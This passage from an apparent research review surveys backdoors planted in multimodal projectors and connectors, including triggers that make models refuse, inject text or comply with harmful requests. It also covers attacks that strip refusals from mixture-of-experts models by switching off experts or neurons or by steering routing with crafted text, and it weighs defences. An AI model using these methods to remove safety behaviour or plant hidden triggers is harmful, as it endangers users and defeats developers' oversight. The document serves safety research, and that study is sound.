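The same team asked where a picture's content becomes recognisable. The projector might pass on simple visual features that the language model gradually turns into concepts, or it might pass on the concepts themselves, leaving the language model only to put them into words.

A common tool for this question is the logit lens. It takes an activation h from any layer and scores it against u_w, the vector that the output layer uses for a word w, by computing u_w·h. For a picture of a dog on grass, the logit lens gave "dog" for the dog's patches only from the middle layers onwards, which suggests that the language model does the work. But the logit lens assumes that early layers represent words in the same way as the last one. Lee and colleagues therefore used a Jacobian lens, which scores activations at layer ℓ against a different vector:

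v = average of ∂(u_w·h_final)/∂h_ℓ

This lens measures how much a small change at layer ℓ would raise the word's final score, so it approximately accounts for what the later layers do. With it, the dog's patches gave "dog" by layer 12 of 78. A linear probe on the projector's output already separated objects from background with an AUC of 0.96, and the language model's layers raised the AUC by at most 0.03.

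The team then tested whether these directions affect answers. When they added the "cat" direction to the dog's patches, the score for "cat" overtook the score for "dog" in at least 22 of 24 trials. A random direction of the same size, and two other controls, changed at most one trial. Adding the "cat" direction to the words of the question changed none. The altered model still usually reported the dog's colour correctly.

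This is good evidence that concepts are present when a picture enters GLM-5.2, but the encoder, not the projector, may have created them. The result also may not apply to smaller models, since the same intervention changed at most 1 of 12 answers in the Qwen3 systems, even though they had named the animals correctly. A dog is also a much simpler concept than harmfulness, and Zou and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests became hard to tell apart in LLaVA's activations once a picture was involved.

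### What the first stage of training does

*Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues, 2026) seems to point the other way. It concludes that the usual caption stage, which comes before joint training with the language model, does only coarse matching, moving image vectors into a range the language model can work with.

One reason is that the projector needs little data. A small vision-language model averaged 30.9 across 16 tests when the team skipped the caption stage, 37.1 when they used a tenth of the 558,000 captioned pictures, and 38.2 when they used all of them. A tenth of the data therefore gave about 85% of the benefit.

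The team also blended the weights of two projectors trained on different datasets. An equal mixture did slightly better than either original. This worked only because both projectors had started from the same random weights. When the starting points differed, each projector still scored about 80 on a captioning measure, but the mixture scored 0.7.

Finally, they built a projector called PORTAL without any captions or training. Its main step is the map Wx + b, with

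W = V_t · diag(σ_t/σ_s) · V_sᵀ and b = μ_t − Wμ_s

Here μ_s and μ_t are the averages of the image features and the word vectors, the columns of V_s and V_t are the main directions in which each varies, and σ_s and σ_t are the spreads along those directions. In one dimension, if image features average 10 with a spread of 4, and word vectors average 0 with a spread of 0.5, a feature of 14 becomes 0.5, because both values are one spread above their averages. The formula does not pair images with the words that describe them, such as a picture of a dog with the word "dog".

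After the usual joint training, models that started with PORTAL scored 96% to 106% as high as models that started with a caption-trained projector, across seven combinations of encoder and language model. Models that started with a random projector scored 82% to about 100% as high. Much of the ability therefore comes from joint training, when the language model can learn to interpret whatever the projector outputs.

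GLM-5.2 could not adapt in this way, because its weights stayed fixed. Lee and colleagues also began with a coarse match, converting Kimi's own projector with a linear map between the two models' word vectors. That map fitted poorly in the pairs they measured, so the projector had to learn the rest through gradual training. The two studies are therefore compatible. A coarse match is enough if the language model will adapt later, but the projector has to learn the detail if the language model can't change.

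The important result for safety is that many projectors do equally well. If projectors with very different weights get similar scores on ordinary tests, a developer can't learn much from those scores about what else a particular projector does.

### Four backdoors in one small part

*ProjLens* (2026) examines how much unwanted behaviour can be trained into a projector. The researchers trained only the projector of LLaVA-1.5-7B, using ordinary examples mixed with ones that paired a visual trigger with the attacker's chosen answer. The resulting backdoors changed none of the language model's weights, unlike an adapter backdoor, which changes the language model's computation.

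They planted four backdoors, each in a separate copy of the model. The last two columns show general ability, measured by MathVista (mathematics with pictures) and POPE (judging whether an object appears in a picture).

| Behaviour with the trigger | Trigger | Success | MathVista (24.3% before) | POPE (80.2% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse an ordinary question | noise across the picture | 91.8% | 21.9% | 80.9% |
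| Add a fixed sentence to a caption | coloured patch | 98.3% | 23.9% | 79.2% |
| Describe a different picture | icon | 97.0% | 23.9% | 82.2% |
| Agree to a harmful request | oil-painting style | 82.0% | 17.7% | 62.5% |

*ProjLens* describes general ability as preserved, which is fair for the first three backdoors, but the fourth seriously damaged it. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions where guessing scores about 50%, the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

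Some triggers were too small to work. Noise across the whole picture caused a refusal 91.8% of the time, but noise of the same strength in one small area did so only 7.65% of the time, and a tiny coloured patch only 1.5%. The researchers trained a classifier to detect triggers from the projector's output, and it did much worse on these two triggers than on the four that worked. They argue that a trigger has to alter enough image vectors for the projector to learn the difference.

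The backdoors also had a faint effect on how the model handled ordinary pictures. With the first backdoor, the average probability that the model assigned to each token of the refusal rose from 13% to 51% even without a trigger. The model still answered normally, because a refusal of 20 tokens at 51% each has a total probability of roughly one in 700,000. Testers who read only the answers would therefore miss the shift. They might notice it if they could measure token probabilities and already suspected that particular reply.

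### Removing a backdoor and rebuilding it

The researchers compared each poisoned projector with the clean one it came from. For each of the projector's two weight matrices, the change is

ΔW = W_poisoned − W_clean

The researchers split the difference between the poisoned and clean weights into independent pieces by singular value, as the adapter detectors do, and kept the k strongest as ΔW_k. If those pieces carry the backdoor, subtracting ΔW_k from the poisoned weights should remove it, and adding ΔW_k to the clean weights should create it.

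A few pieces of ΔW accounted for most of the refusal backdoor. Removing the strongest piece of the second matrix's change raised accuracy on triggered pictures from 6% to 66%, about the same as on ordinary pictures. Adding one piece to each matrix of the clean projector had no effect, but adding three to each reproduced the backdoor with a 75% success rate. Nothing about ΔW as a whole looked suspicious. In three of the four backdoors, the strongest piece made up only about a fifth of the second matrix's total change, and in none of them did an individual neuron respond only to the trigger.

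Removal worked unevenly for the other backdoors. With the harmful-request backdoor, removing one piece from the first matrix raised the share of harmless responses from 29% to 87%, but removing one from the second raised it only to 38%. For the two captioning backdoors, even the best removal left caption quality below half its level on ordinary pictures. The experiments also lacked a matched control. Removing an equally large random part of ΔW would show whether the backdoor depends on the strongest pieces in particular or fails once the change shrinks enough.

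The method requires the clean weights. A developer who fine-tuned a clean projector on poisoned data would still have them, and could try to keep the useful part of the training. Someone who downloaded a poisoned projector usually wouldn't have them, and if they did, they could install the clean version instead.

*ProjLens* also proposes how the triggers work. The poisoned projector moved nearly all image vectors in the same direction relative to the clean projector's output, with or without a trigger. In the refusal backdoor, the vocabulary entries closest to this direction included "I" and "m", which begin "I'm sorry". Vectors that were longer when they left the encoder moved further, with a correlation above 0.95. The researchers suggest that a trigger changes the lengths of some vectors, so the projector moves them far enough to cause the attacker's answer.

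The shared direction is convincing, but the evidence about length is weak. Almost any change to a projector moves longer vectors further, because doubling the input vector x also doubles the shift ΔWx, so the same correlation could appear after harmless fine-tuning. A better test would be to change the lengths of the vectors without adding a trigger and check whether the backdoor activates.

### Safer and less safe at the same time

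While the researchers were installing the harmful-request backdoor, the model became much safer on inputs without the trigger, where its share of harmless responses rose from 25% to 99%.

"Clean" here means only that the picture had no trigger. The inputs came from VLBreakBench, a collection of jailbreak attempts against vision-language models, and the unmodified LLaVA had failed on three quarters of them. *ProjLens* describes the answers in the clean training examples only as benign, but the model assigned them a much higher probability after training, so they were most likely refusals or other safe replies. In effect, the projector learned ordinary safety behavior and a backdoor in the same training.

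The result shows that changing one part of a model can greatly improve its safety, but the improvement can be easy to undo. Changing only the projector made the model respond safely to almost every request in one set, but redrawing the picture in a different style reversed this. Even without that trigger, an attacker could bypass the projector by sending a request with no picture, which would reach the original, less safe language model. Anyone with the weights could also put the old projector back.

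The size of the effect doesn't show that the projector is an especially effective place to intervene, because the study had no matched control that trained another part of the model. The researchers also didn't measure over-refusal, so they can't rule out that the model learned to refuse questions about pictures in general. That would also explain why it scored well on harmful requests and badly on POPE.

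The 82% success rate seems to count replies that begin with the attacker's fixed opening phrase, not harmful answers in general, because the unmodified model had a success rate of 0% on the triggered requests even though it gave harmful responses to 75% of the untriggered ones. If so, a reply could count as a success without containing anything useful.

### A backdoor that crosses between pictures and sound

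All four of these backdoors use pictures for both training and the trigger. Wang and colleagues, who studied projectors from strangers, tested whether an attacker could plant a backdoor with one kind of input and activate it with another. For example, a company might install a projector poisoned through sound in a product that accepts only pictures.

The researchers used PandaGPT and NExT-GPT, whose encoder places pictures, sound and text in one shared space, and ChatBridge, whose connector uses learned query vectors. Through training, they made one small region of the connector's output space trigger a fixed, harmless test sentence. They then slightly altered other inputs until the connector mapped them to the same region. The table shows how often the models produced the complete sentence.

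| Model | Poisoned through | Activated by pictures | By sound | By text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaGPT | pictures | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| PandaGPT | sound | 74.5% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| PandaGPT | text | 92.5% | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| NExT-GPT | pictures | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| NExT-GPT | sound | 96.0% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| NExT-GPT | text | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| ChatBridge | pictures | 100% | 61.0% | – |
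| ChatBridge | sound | 89.0% | 100% | – |

Nine of the 14 combinations that cross from one kind of input to another exceeded 95%. These figures are the best results for each combination within fixed limits on how much an input could change.

Only the pictures were in a form that a user could upload, and for them, success across input types ranged from 74.5% to 99.0%. For text, the researchers altered the vectors that the encoder produces, which may not correspond to any typed sentence. For sound, they altered extracted features instead of recordings.

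In the most important control, Wang and colleagues optimised inputs directly against an unmodified PandaGPT, because altered inputs can sometimes force a particular answer from a model that has no backdoor. Pictures produced the target sentence 81.5% of the time, sounds 98.5% and text vectors 99.2%. Poisoning the connector through pictures therefore added 18 percentage points for pictures and less than one point for sound or text. Wang and colleagues point out that attacking the clean system requires detailed feedback from the model, whereas their attacker can prepare everything in advance. This is a real advantage against a private system, but it matters less when the encoder, connector and language model are all public, because an attacker can then get the same feedback from a local copy.

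The poisoned connectors didn't produce the test sentence on ordinary inputs, and their captions scored about as well as before. Their weights stayed close to the clean ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.998 after poisoning through pictures and above 0.97 after poisoning through sound or text. A similarity of 0.97 can still be a sizeable change, since two sets of weights of equal length would differ by about a quarter of that length. The paper measured a relative change of 24% for sound and 21% for text. A buyer would need a clean copy to make this comparison, and innocent differences in training data also change the weights.

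### Defences and what they cost

Wang and colleagues tried two ways of repairing the PandaGPT connector that had been poisoned through pictures, and three ways of filtering the pictures it receives. They then let the attacker tailor the altered pictures to each filter. Caption quality was 0.185 with no defence.

| Defence | Caption quality | Success with altered pictures | After the attacker adapts |
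|---|---|---|---|
| Train on clean data, 20 passes | 0.188 | 81.0% | – |
| Prune 30% of the connector | 0.171 | 96.2% | – |
| Prune 40% of the connector | 0.165 | 4.0% | – |
| Light JPEG compression | 0.179 | 0% | 93.0% |
| Moderate blur | 0.174 | 0% | 97.5% |
| 4-bit colour | 0.181 | 0% | 99.0% |

The filters stopped only attackers who didn't know about them. Further training on clean data barely helped, and attacks using altered sounds and text still succeeded more than 99% of the time.

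Pruning, which deletes the parts of a network that seem least useful, worked much better once it reached 40%. It cut the attack's success rate to 4% for pictures, 15% for sound and 25% for text. Wang and colleagues consider the 11% loss of caption quality too large. Some developers might accept it, but captioning is only one ability, and the sharp change between 30% and 40% suggests that the right amount of pruning would be hard to choose in advance. The team didn't test an attacker who knew about the pruning.

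A developer can also avoid the problem by training their own projector instead of using a stranger's. Gröger and colleagues completed the caption stage for a 7-billion-parameter model in under four hours on eight GPUs, which is cheap for a company. But training a projector in-house doesn't protect against poisoned training data, which is how the *ProjLens* backdoors were introduced.

### Projectors built for safety

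Researchers tried adding safety measures at the projector before most of the attacks above appeared. *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2024) left LLaVA's projector in place and added three safety modules. The encoder's output goes through both the original projector and a new safety projector. Safety tokens, which are vectors learned in training, go in front of each projector's output. A safety head combines the safety projector's output with the user's text and classifies the risk by type and severity. If it finds a risk, the system adds a safety instruction to the prompt.

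*PSA-VLM* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) presented the same design later that year and compared it with ordinary safety fine-tuning. GPT-4 scored the answers in a safety test called RTVLM, giving safer answers higher scores.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.39 |
| With the safety modules | 8.18 |
| With the safety modules and an adapter on the language model | 8.26 |
| With VLGuard fine-tuning through an adapter, no new modules | 8.09 |

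The modules clearly improved on the original model but did only slightly better than fine-tuning on Zong and colleagues' VLGuard dataset. They also had an advantage, because their training data included most of RTVLM and the rest was used for testing.

The safety projector itself may have contributed little to the improvement. In the earlier paper, Liu and colleagues tested versions without the head, the tokens or both. On pornographic images, the score was 1.51 with neither, 1.61 with the tokens alone and 7.64 with the head alone. Most of the improvement on those images therefore came from the head, a classifier that recognises the risk much as Krishna and colleagues' side network does for text. No version removed only the safety projector, so its contribution remains unknown.

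On XSTest, the version with an adapter answered fewer unsafe questions (7%, down from 26.5%) but also fewer safe ones (78%, down from 91%). A simple typed jailbreak still worked 70% of the time, down from 78%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the modules may do less well against more sophisticated attacks.

Of the 2025 methods described earlier, ReGap also works on the projector but is simpler, because it changes how developers train the original one instead of adding a module. ShiftDC and VLM-GUARD act inside the language model, where a correction can also cover typed requests that never pass through the projector.

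## How changing a mixture-of-experts router changes refusals

Unlike a projector, a router also processes typed requests, so several teams have tried to weaken or strengthen refusals by changing which experts the routers select while the model runs. This doesn't require training the model itself.

### From scores to an output

If r_e is expert e's score for the current token and S is the set of experts that the router selects, each expert in S gets the weight

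w_e = exp(r_e) / (sum of exp(r_j) over every expert j in S)

Suppose a router scores four experts 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.1, and keeps the top two. The first two get weights of 0.62 and 0.38. If an experimenter disables the first expert, the router selects the second and third, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. This changes the output without changing any expert's parameters.

Removing an expert can affect refusals if the experts contribute different amounts to them. Suppose the first three experts add 3, 1 and −1 along the refusal direction. Normally the router gives the first two experts weights of 0.62 and 0.38, so the layer adds 0.62 × 3 + 0.38 × 1 = 2.24. Without the first expert, the router gives the second and third weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the layer adds only 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × (−1) = 0.46. Later layers may amplify or cancel the difference, because their routers receive a different vector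 and may select different experts.

Mixtral has 256 experts in total, and newer models have many more. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026), a study of steering through routers, lists Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with 256 experts and a shared expert in each of 40 layers. In each layer, the router selects eight of the 256 per token. Shared experts process every token whatever the router selects, so changing the routing can't switch them off.

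### Switching off a handful of experts

*SAFEx* (2025), an early attempt to find the experts behind refusals, recorded which experts were most active on harmful requests, repeated the count on many random samples, and listed the experts that ranked highly every time. It then dropped from this list any experts that were also highly active on jailbreak versions of the same requests, on the theory that the remaining experts produce the refusals that jailbreaks avoid. Switching off these remaining experts had a similar effect in four models.

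| Model | Experts switched off | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

The number of experts switched off doesn't alone explain the result. When the researchers skipped the repeated sampling, they got a different list of 15 experts for the Qwen3 model, and switching those off cut refusals only to 86.6%. But they didn't report the effect of switching off randomly chosen experts, or test the models' ordinary abilities.

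*SAFEx* also argues that mixture-of-experts models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks in general. Jailbreaks cut the refusal rate by 48 percentage points in Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 28 in Qwen3-32B, which isn't a mixture-of-experts model. But the first model uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, while the second uses all 32 billion, and this difference could explain some of the gap.

*Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) introduces SteerMoE, which compares how often each expert is active in paired examples of opposite behaviour, such as safe and unsafe answers. It can then force experts on as well as off. The 2026 conference version reports tests of six models on 11 benchmarks, in which steering towards unsafe behaviour lowered safety by 41%, or by 100% when combined with existing jailbreaks. The typical effect may be smaller than these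 headline figures.

Other teams found mixed results when they repeated these methods. In *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested SteerMoE and *SAFEx* on four models. SteerMoE raised the average attack success rate from 16% to 50%, but the rate on OLMoE was only 14%. The average rate with *SAFEx* was 31%.

### Searching for an unsafe route

Jiang and colleagues tried many random selections of experts, one layer at a time, rather than looking for experts that are active during refusals. They measured how much each selection made the model more likely to begin its reply with a word such as "sure". DeepSeek-V2-Lite selects 6 of 64 experts in each layer, which allows about 75 million combinations per layer, so they could test only a tiny sample.

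Some layers mattered much more than others. The team took the most influential layers and made each one use the best selection of experts they had found for it, keeping that selection the same for every question in JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. A language model judged the answers. The average attack success rate rose from 16% to 34% with one layer changed, 47% with two and 55% with five. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, changing five layers raised it from 15% to 79%.

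Random selections in five random layers of the same model raised the rate only to 24%, so disrupting the routing doesn't explain the whole effect. When the team chose the selections using a different set of requests from the test questions, the success rate was still 69%.

The team kept the best of many selections for each layer, while the control used random ones without a search. A search of the same size over changes to attention layers might also find some that suppress refusals. The closest comparison in the study is an earlier method that nearly switches off one attention head, a part of an attention layer. It reached 29% on average, whereas changing the routing of one layer, with the selection tailored to each question, reached 49%. The two methods differ in the size of the change and the amount of searching, so this is only weak evidence that changing the routing affects refusals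 more.

A more detailed search, which chose experts separately for each token and layer, reached 90% on average. It could restart if a judge rejected the answer, and allowing more attempts raised the figure for DeepSeek-V2-Lite from 85% to 94%. This shows that routes to harmful answers exist for nearly every question, but each route is a long list of separate choices made for one question, so the result is weak evidence about whether safety depends on a few experts.

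### Silencing many experts, or parts of them

*Large Language Lobotomy* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) reports a much larger change. The researchers paired harmful requests with harmless ones in nearly the same words and recorded which experts processed each token. Using only these records, a small network learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and averaged 93% accuracy. The researchers ranked experts by their influence on the network's decision, then switched them off in that order until the model answered or its output became incoherent.

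Switching off selected experts raised the average attack success rate across eight models from 7.3% to 70.4%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen experts raised it to 16.9%. A human reviewer removed nonsensical answers that an automated judge had counted as harmful.

However, when the method was most successful, it switched off 19.5% of all experts on average, ranging from 8.7% in Pangu-Pro-MoE to 47.7% in Mixtral. In the Qwen3 model, it switched off about 700 experts, compared with 12 in *SAFEx*. The procedure also gave each request many chances to succeed. When the team instead switched off a fixed 20% of the experts linked to refusal, the average success rate was only 27.5%. At 40%, it fell to 24.8%, partly because two models no longer wrote coherent text.

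*GateBreaker* (Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) makes a smaller change and leaves the routing intact. It uses the router only to find experts that are often active on harmful requests, then switches off the neurons in those experts that respond more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones. Switching off an average of 2.6% of the neurons in the targeted layers raised attack success on the same eight models from 7.4% to 64.9%. Switching off the same number of random neurons gave 7.8%, or 11.8% when the random neurons came from the selected experts.

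The two teams used the same five tests of ordinary ability. The table shows the average over the eight models.

| Test | Silencing experts: before | After | GateBreaker: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 82.3% | 77.1% | 59.4% | 52.8% |
| OpenBookQA (science with reasoning) | 81.1% | 74.0% | 56.0% | 51.4% |
| CoLA (grammar) | 73.8% | 72.7% | 74.9% | 70.2% |
| RTE (whether one sentence implies another) | 77.9% | 80.4% | 80.8% | 77.9% |
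| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 63.4% | 59.7% | 50.3% | 47.9% |

These losses are too small for general damage to explain the missing refusals, although some models lost much more. Silencing lowered Mixtral's average score by nearly 9 points, and GateBreaker cut Phi-3.5-MoE's score on ARC from 64% to 43%. The scores are an imperfect measure of ability, because they must partly reflect whether the models answered in the expected format. The teams measured very different ARC scores for the same unmodified models, and in the GateBreaker study Phi scored 13% on WinoGrande, where guessing between two options gives about 50%.

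Wu and colleagues doubt that any expert is dedicated to safety. The experts that were most active on harmful requests were also active on harmless ones, and attack success rose when the team expanded the search to less active experts. In four models with shared experts, removing neurons only from the shared experts raised attack success to 37% on average, close to the 39% from removing them only from routed experts. Refusals therefore depend partly on shared experts, which the router does not control. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) explores this further by steering refusals through a single expert's output.

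### Does an expert's activity show its importance?

Most of these methods start from how often the router selects an expert. But an expert that is selected often may do routine language work unrelated to refusals, and one that is rarely used may still affect them a great deal. Siddiky and colleagues compared selection frequency with a measure of influence in five models.

Their measure uses the row of the router's matrix that produces expert e's score, W_e. For a given prompt, the team calculated

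sensitivity of e = average of |∂L/∂W_e,i| over the numbers i in the row

where L is the model's error in predicting the prompt's own tokens. The sensitivity is high if slightly changing the row would noticeably change those predictions. They averaged it over 500 harmful prompts, subtracted the average over 500 harmless ones, and ranked the experts by the difference. A second ranking did the same with activity in place of sensitivity.

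The sensitivity score doesn't measure refusal directly, because its calculation uses only the prompt, not the model's reply. In a separate experiment, the team tested the link to refusals by switching off the top-ranked experts and counting refusals on 100 new harmful prompts.

They tested five sets of experts in each of five models, for 25 settings in total. The sets handled about 1% to 5% of the routing traffic from harmful prompts. In 24 settings, switching off experts chosen by sensitivity reduced refusals more than switching off the same number chosen by activity. The exception was the smallest set in Qwen3, where refusals fell by 1% with experts chosen by sensitivity and 4% with those chosen by activity. In all 25 settings, choosing by sensitivity reduced refusals more than the average of ten random choices.

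Sets with the same number of experts can still process very different numbers of tokens, so the team repeated the comparison with activity-based and random sets that handled about the same share of traffic as the sensitivity-based ones. Choosing experts by sensitivity again had the largest effect on refusals in 24 of 25 settings. In DeepSeek-MoE, with about 5% of the traffic affected, refusals fell by 28% when experts were chosen by sensitivity, 10% by activity and 6% at random.

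The sensitive experts also tended to be in later layers. Choosing experts by sensitivity still did better than the layer-matched control, which picks the same number of active experts from the same layers, in 23 of 25 settings and tied in the other two. The table shows each model's largest fall in refusals alongside the result for this control.

| Model | Experts switched off | Refusals before (of 100) | After, chosen by sensitivity | After, layer-matched control |
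|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 21 of 1,024 | 34 | 9 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 35 of 1,728 | 82 | 59 | 78 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57 of 6,144 | 94 | 74 | 93 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5 of 256 | 58 | 49 | 54 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 31 of 1,440 | 94 | 82 | 93 |

The result is good evidence that some experts affect refusals more than others, and that an expert's activity is a poor guide to its effect. The evidence is weaker than agreement in 24 out of 25 independent experiments would be, because the sets for each model overlap and use the same 100 prompts. It is closer to five related experiments that agree.

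It is also much weaker evidence that safety depends on just a few experts. OLMoE refused few requests to begin with, and in the other four models the largest reductions were between 13% and 28%, so most refusals remained. These figures also come from the best of five settings for each model, so they slightly overstate the method's effect. Switching off more experts didn't always help. In Mixtral, refusals fell from 58 to 49 with five experts off, but only to 56 with eleven off.

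The much higher success rates for silencing don't contradict this, because that method switched off around ten times as many experts in the Qwen3 family and adjusted the number for every request. Siddiky and colleagues used the same small set throughout. A fixed set is the better test of whether a few experts are generally responsible for refusals, but a flexible one better shows whether an attacker who controls the model can get an answer.

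Siddiky and colleagues also looked into why OLMoE was so much easier to affect. In all five models, harmful prompts relied on a narrower group of experts than harmless ones did, and the models with the largest difference tended to lose the most refusals. The rank correlation was 0.90, but with only five models, one that strong would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The two kinds of prompt also shared many experts, with between four and seven of the ten most used on harmful prompts also among the ten most used on harmless ones.

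The models still answered all 100 harmless test prompts without refusing or producing broken text. The study didn't measure whether those answers were as accurate as before, so it can't rule out a loss of ability that isn't obvious from reading them.

### Steering towards safer answers

The same kind of change can make models safer. SteerMoE raised safety scores by up to 20% by reversing which relevant experts it activated and deactivated. It could lower scores by twice as much, though models that already refuse most harmful requests have little room to improve.

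MASCing makes a gentler adjustment. In te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MASCing*, the developer adds a fixed amount to the scores of some experts and subtracts it from others:

new score = r_e + σ·s_e

Here σ is the usual spread of scores in that layer and s_e is the adjustment for expert e, which is zero for most experts. In the example with four experts, adding 1.2 to the third expert's score raises it from 0.5 to 1.7. The third expert then replaces the second, and the weights become 0.57 and 0.43. For another token, the third expert might score too low for the same adjustment to make a difference, so the router still responds to the text, but with a bias.

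The team chose the adjustments by training a small network to predict a model's behaviour from its router scores, then searching for a few changes that would shift the prediction. They tested three uses on seven models.

| Aim | Success before | Success after | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist jailbreaks spread over several messages | 52.5% | 83.9% | refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most 4.3% |
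| Allow adult content | 52.6% | 82.0% | harmful answers to unrelated requests changed by at most 3.4% |
| Decline to give political opinions | 31.8% | 75.4% | declining other questions changed by at most 4.5% |

The first result held up fairly well against attackers who knew about the defence and adapted their messages to the model's replies. The model resisted 30.7% of their attacks without MASCing and 74.3% with it. About a quarter of the attacks still succeeded, so a developer would need other defences as well.

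The other two uses are evidence that changing the routing can affect how models respond to one kind of request without changing refusals in general. An adjustment that made models generally more compliant would have increased harmful answers to unrelated requests by far more than 3.4%. These uses also show that the same procedure can relax a restriction as easily as it can add one.

Like a safety adapter, the adjustment protects only a model that the developer hosts, because anyone with the weights could restore the original router scores.

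### Can text alone redirect a model?

Switching experts off directly requires control over the running model. A customer of a hosted service can only send text, but that text determines the activations, which determine the router scores. *SAFEx* found that rewriting harmful requests as ordinary jailbreaks led models to use different experts.

Different routing during a jailbreak doesn't prove that the newly selected experts cause the harmful answers. A router's input activations may already indicate whether a request is harmful, so the routing could change because the jailbreak succeeded. Two studies from May 2026 therefore used text designed specifically to affect the routing.

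In *RouteHijack*, Xu, Belguith and colleagues (2026) identified experts that were more active when a model refused a request than when it gave a harmful answer to the same request. They then searched for text that steered an open model away from these experts and towards experts linked to harmful answers. Adding this text to harmful requests raised the average attack success rate across seven open models from 7.1% to 69.3%. Average scores on five language tests fell by only 1.3%.

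They prepared this text with full access to a model's internals, which an outside attacker wouldn't have for a private system. The more relevant tests applied it unchanged to related models:

| Where the text was used | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Seven open models | 7.1% | 69.3% |
| Five related versions of those models | 27.7% | 61.2% |
| Three vision-language models | 2.47% | 38.7% |

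The result for related versions fits what Wu and colleagues found with GateBreaker. They identified neurons in GPT-OSS-20B and switched off the same ones in three models that other developers had fine-tuned from it. Attack success rose from under 1% to 73–84%. Fine-tuning evidently left much of the original refusal mechanism in place. A company that builds a private product from an open model may therefore inherit weaknesses that an attacker can study in the public version.

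Hosted services are a harder target because they may use a larger model, different safety training, and input and output filters. In *MISROUTER*, Fei, He and colleagues (2026) used open models to prepare attack text, then sent it to six commercial services from developers including OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. Combined with an existing jailbreak, their method succeeded 39.7% of the time on average, compared with 20.8% for earlier text-only attacks. The judge counted only answers that contained informative harmful content, not empty replies that merely avoided refusing.

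Prompt text gives much less precise control over routing than direct access to the router. Changing one word can change the router's scores in every layer, and text that produces the desired routing may make the harmful answer less likely or less coherent. Fei and colleagues found that, besides steering away from the experts linked to refusal, they had to steer towards experts that would produce the harmful content and experts that were good at answering questions in general.

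Both attacks work, but it's harder to tell how much of their success comes from routing. RouteHijack also makes refusal words less likely at the start of a reply, and Misrouter has a second stage that directly encourages harmful output. Fei and colleagues confirmed that their text moved the routing in the intended direction on open models, and that removing parts of the routing objective weakened the attack. On the commercial services, they could see only the replies, not the routing. The rise from 20.8% to 39.7% also includes the effect of the existing jailbreak, so the increase over that jailbreak alone would be a better measure of what routing adds.

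## Whether refusals depend on the router or on the experts, and how to repair them

Changing which experts process a request can remove refusals, but researchers disagree about why. One view is that the router sends harmful requests to experts that specialise in refusing them, so refusals disappear when those experts are unavailable. Another is that the router sorts requests by topic, and refusals arise inside whichever experts handle the topic. Forcing a request to other experts might then remove the refusal mainly because those experts are unsuited to its tokens. To repair refusals, a developer would protect the routing if the first view is right and the experts themselves if the second is.

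Experts seem to specialise by topic. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, picked one expert for mathematics in each of ten models and increased its routing weight. Every model then scored higher on a sample of mathematics questions. But a model with experts for mathematics could also have experts for refusing.

### What changes the routing

Zhang and colleagues tested the two views in *RASET* by changing one thing at a time and measuring how the routing responded.

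1. They gave a model a harmful request followed by either a refusal or a compliant answer, and recorded the routing of the answer's tokens.
2. They put a prefix designed to cause a refusal in front of ordinary coding and translation tasks.
3. They rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same topic and similar wording.

The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the routing weights, which is zero when they are identical and grows the more they differ. It also shows how many of the eight most heavily used experts in each layer stayed the same.

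| What changed | Divergence | Experts in common (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or compliance, same request (gpt-oss-20b) | 0.043 | 7.9 |
| The request, both refused (gpt-oss-20b) | 0.247 | 5.3 |
| Refusal or compliance, same request (Qwen3-30B) | 0.014 | 7.2 |
| The request, both refused (Qwen3-30B) | 0.349 | 6.7 |
| Refusal prefix added to coding tasks | 0.010 | 7.0 |
| Refusal prefix added to translation tasks | 0.035 | 7.7 |
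| Coding or translation, both with the prefix | 0.338 | 2.9 |
| Harmful or harmless intent, similar wording | 0.101 | – |
| Random pairs of harmful requests | 0.236 | – |

Routing changed far more with the subject of a request than with refusal or intent. This is good evidence that routers sort mainly by topic, but weaker evidence that routing has little to do with refusals. The model routes the tokens of a given request identically whatever answer follows, so the refusal-or-compliance test can't show whether routing during the request helps the model decide to refuse. The prefix test also left most of the text unchanged, so similar routing is expected.

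The change of intent produced a divergence more than two fifths as large as the one between unrelated harmful requests. Te Lintelo and colleagues' classifier also recognised most harmful requests from routing records alone. Even if topic determines most of the routing, a small part of the routing can therefore carry information about harm.

### Removing refusals with the router frozen

Zhang and colleagues then chose between five and eight experts in each of five models that harmful requests used more heavily than harmless ones did, and trained those experts to comply with harmful requests. They froze all other parameters, including the router's, so training changed only 0.12% to 0.95% of the parameters.

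The table compares this method with SteerMoE and SAFEx, which change which experts the router selects. Each success-rate column adds a requirement to the previous one. The last column shows the fall in accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Method | Harmful | Also readable | Also on topic and specific | MMLU loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
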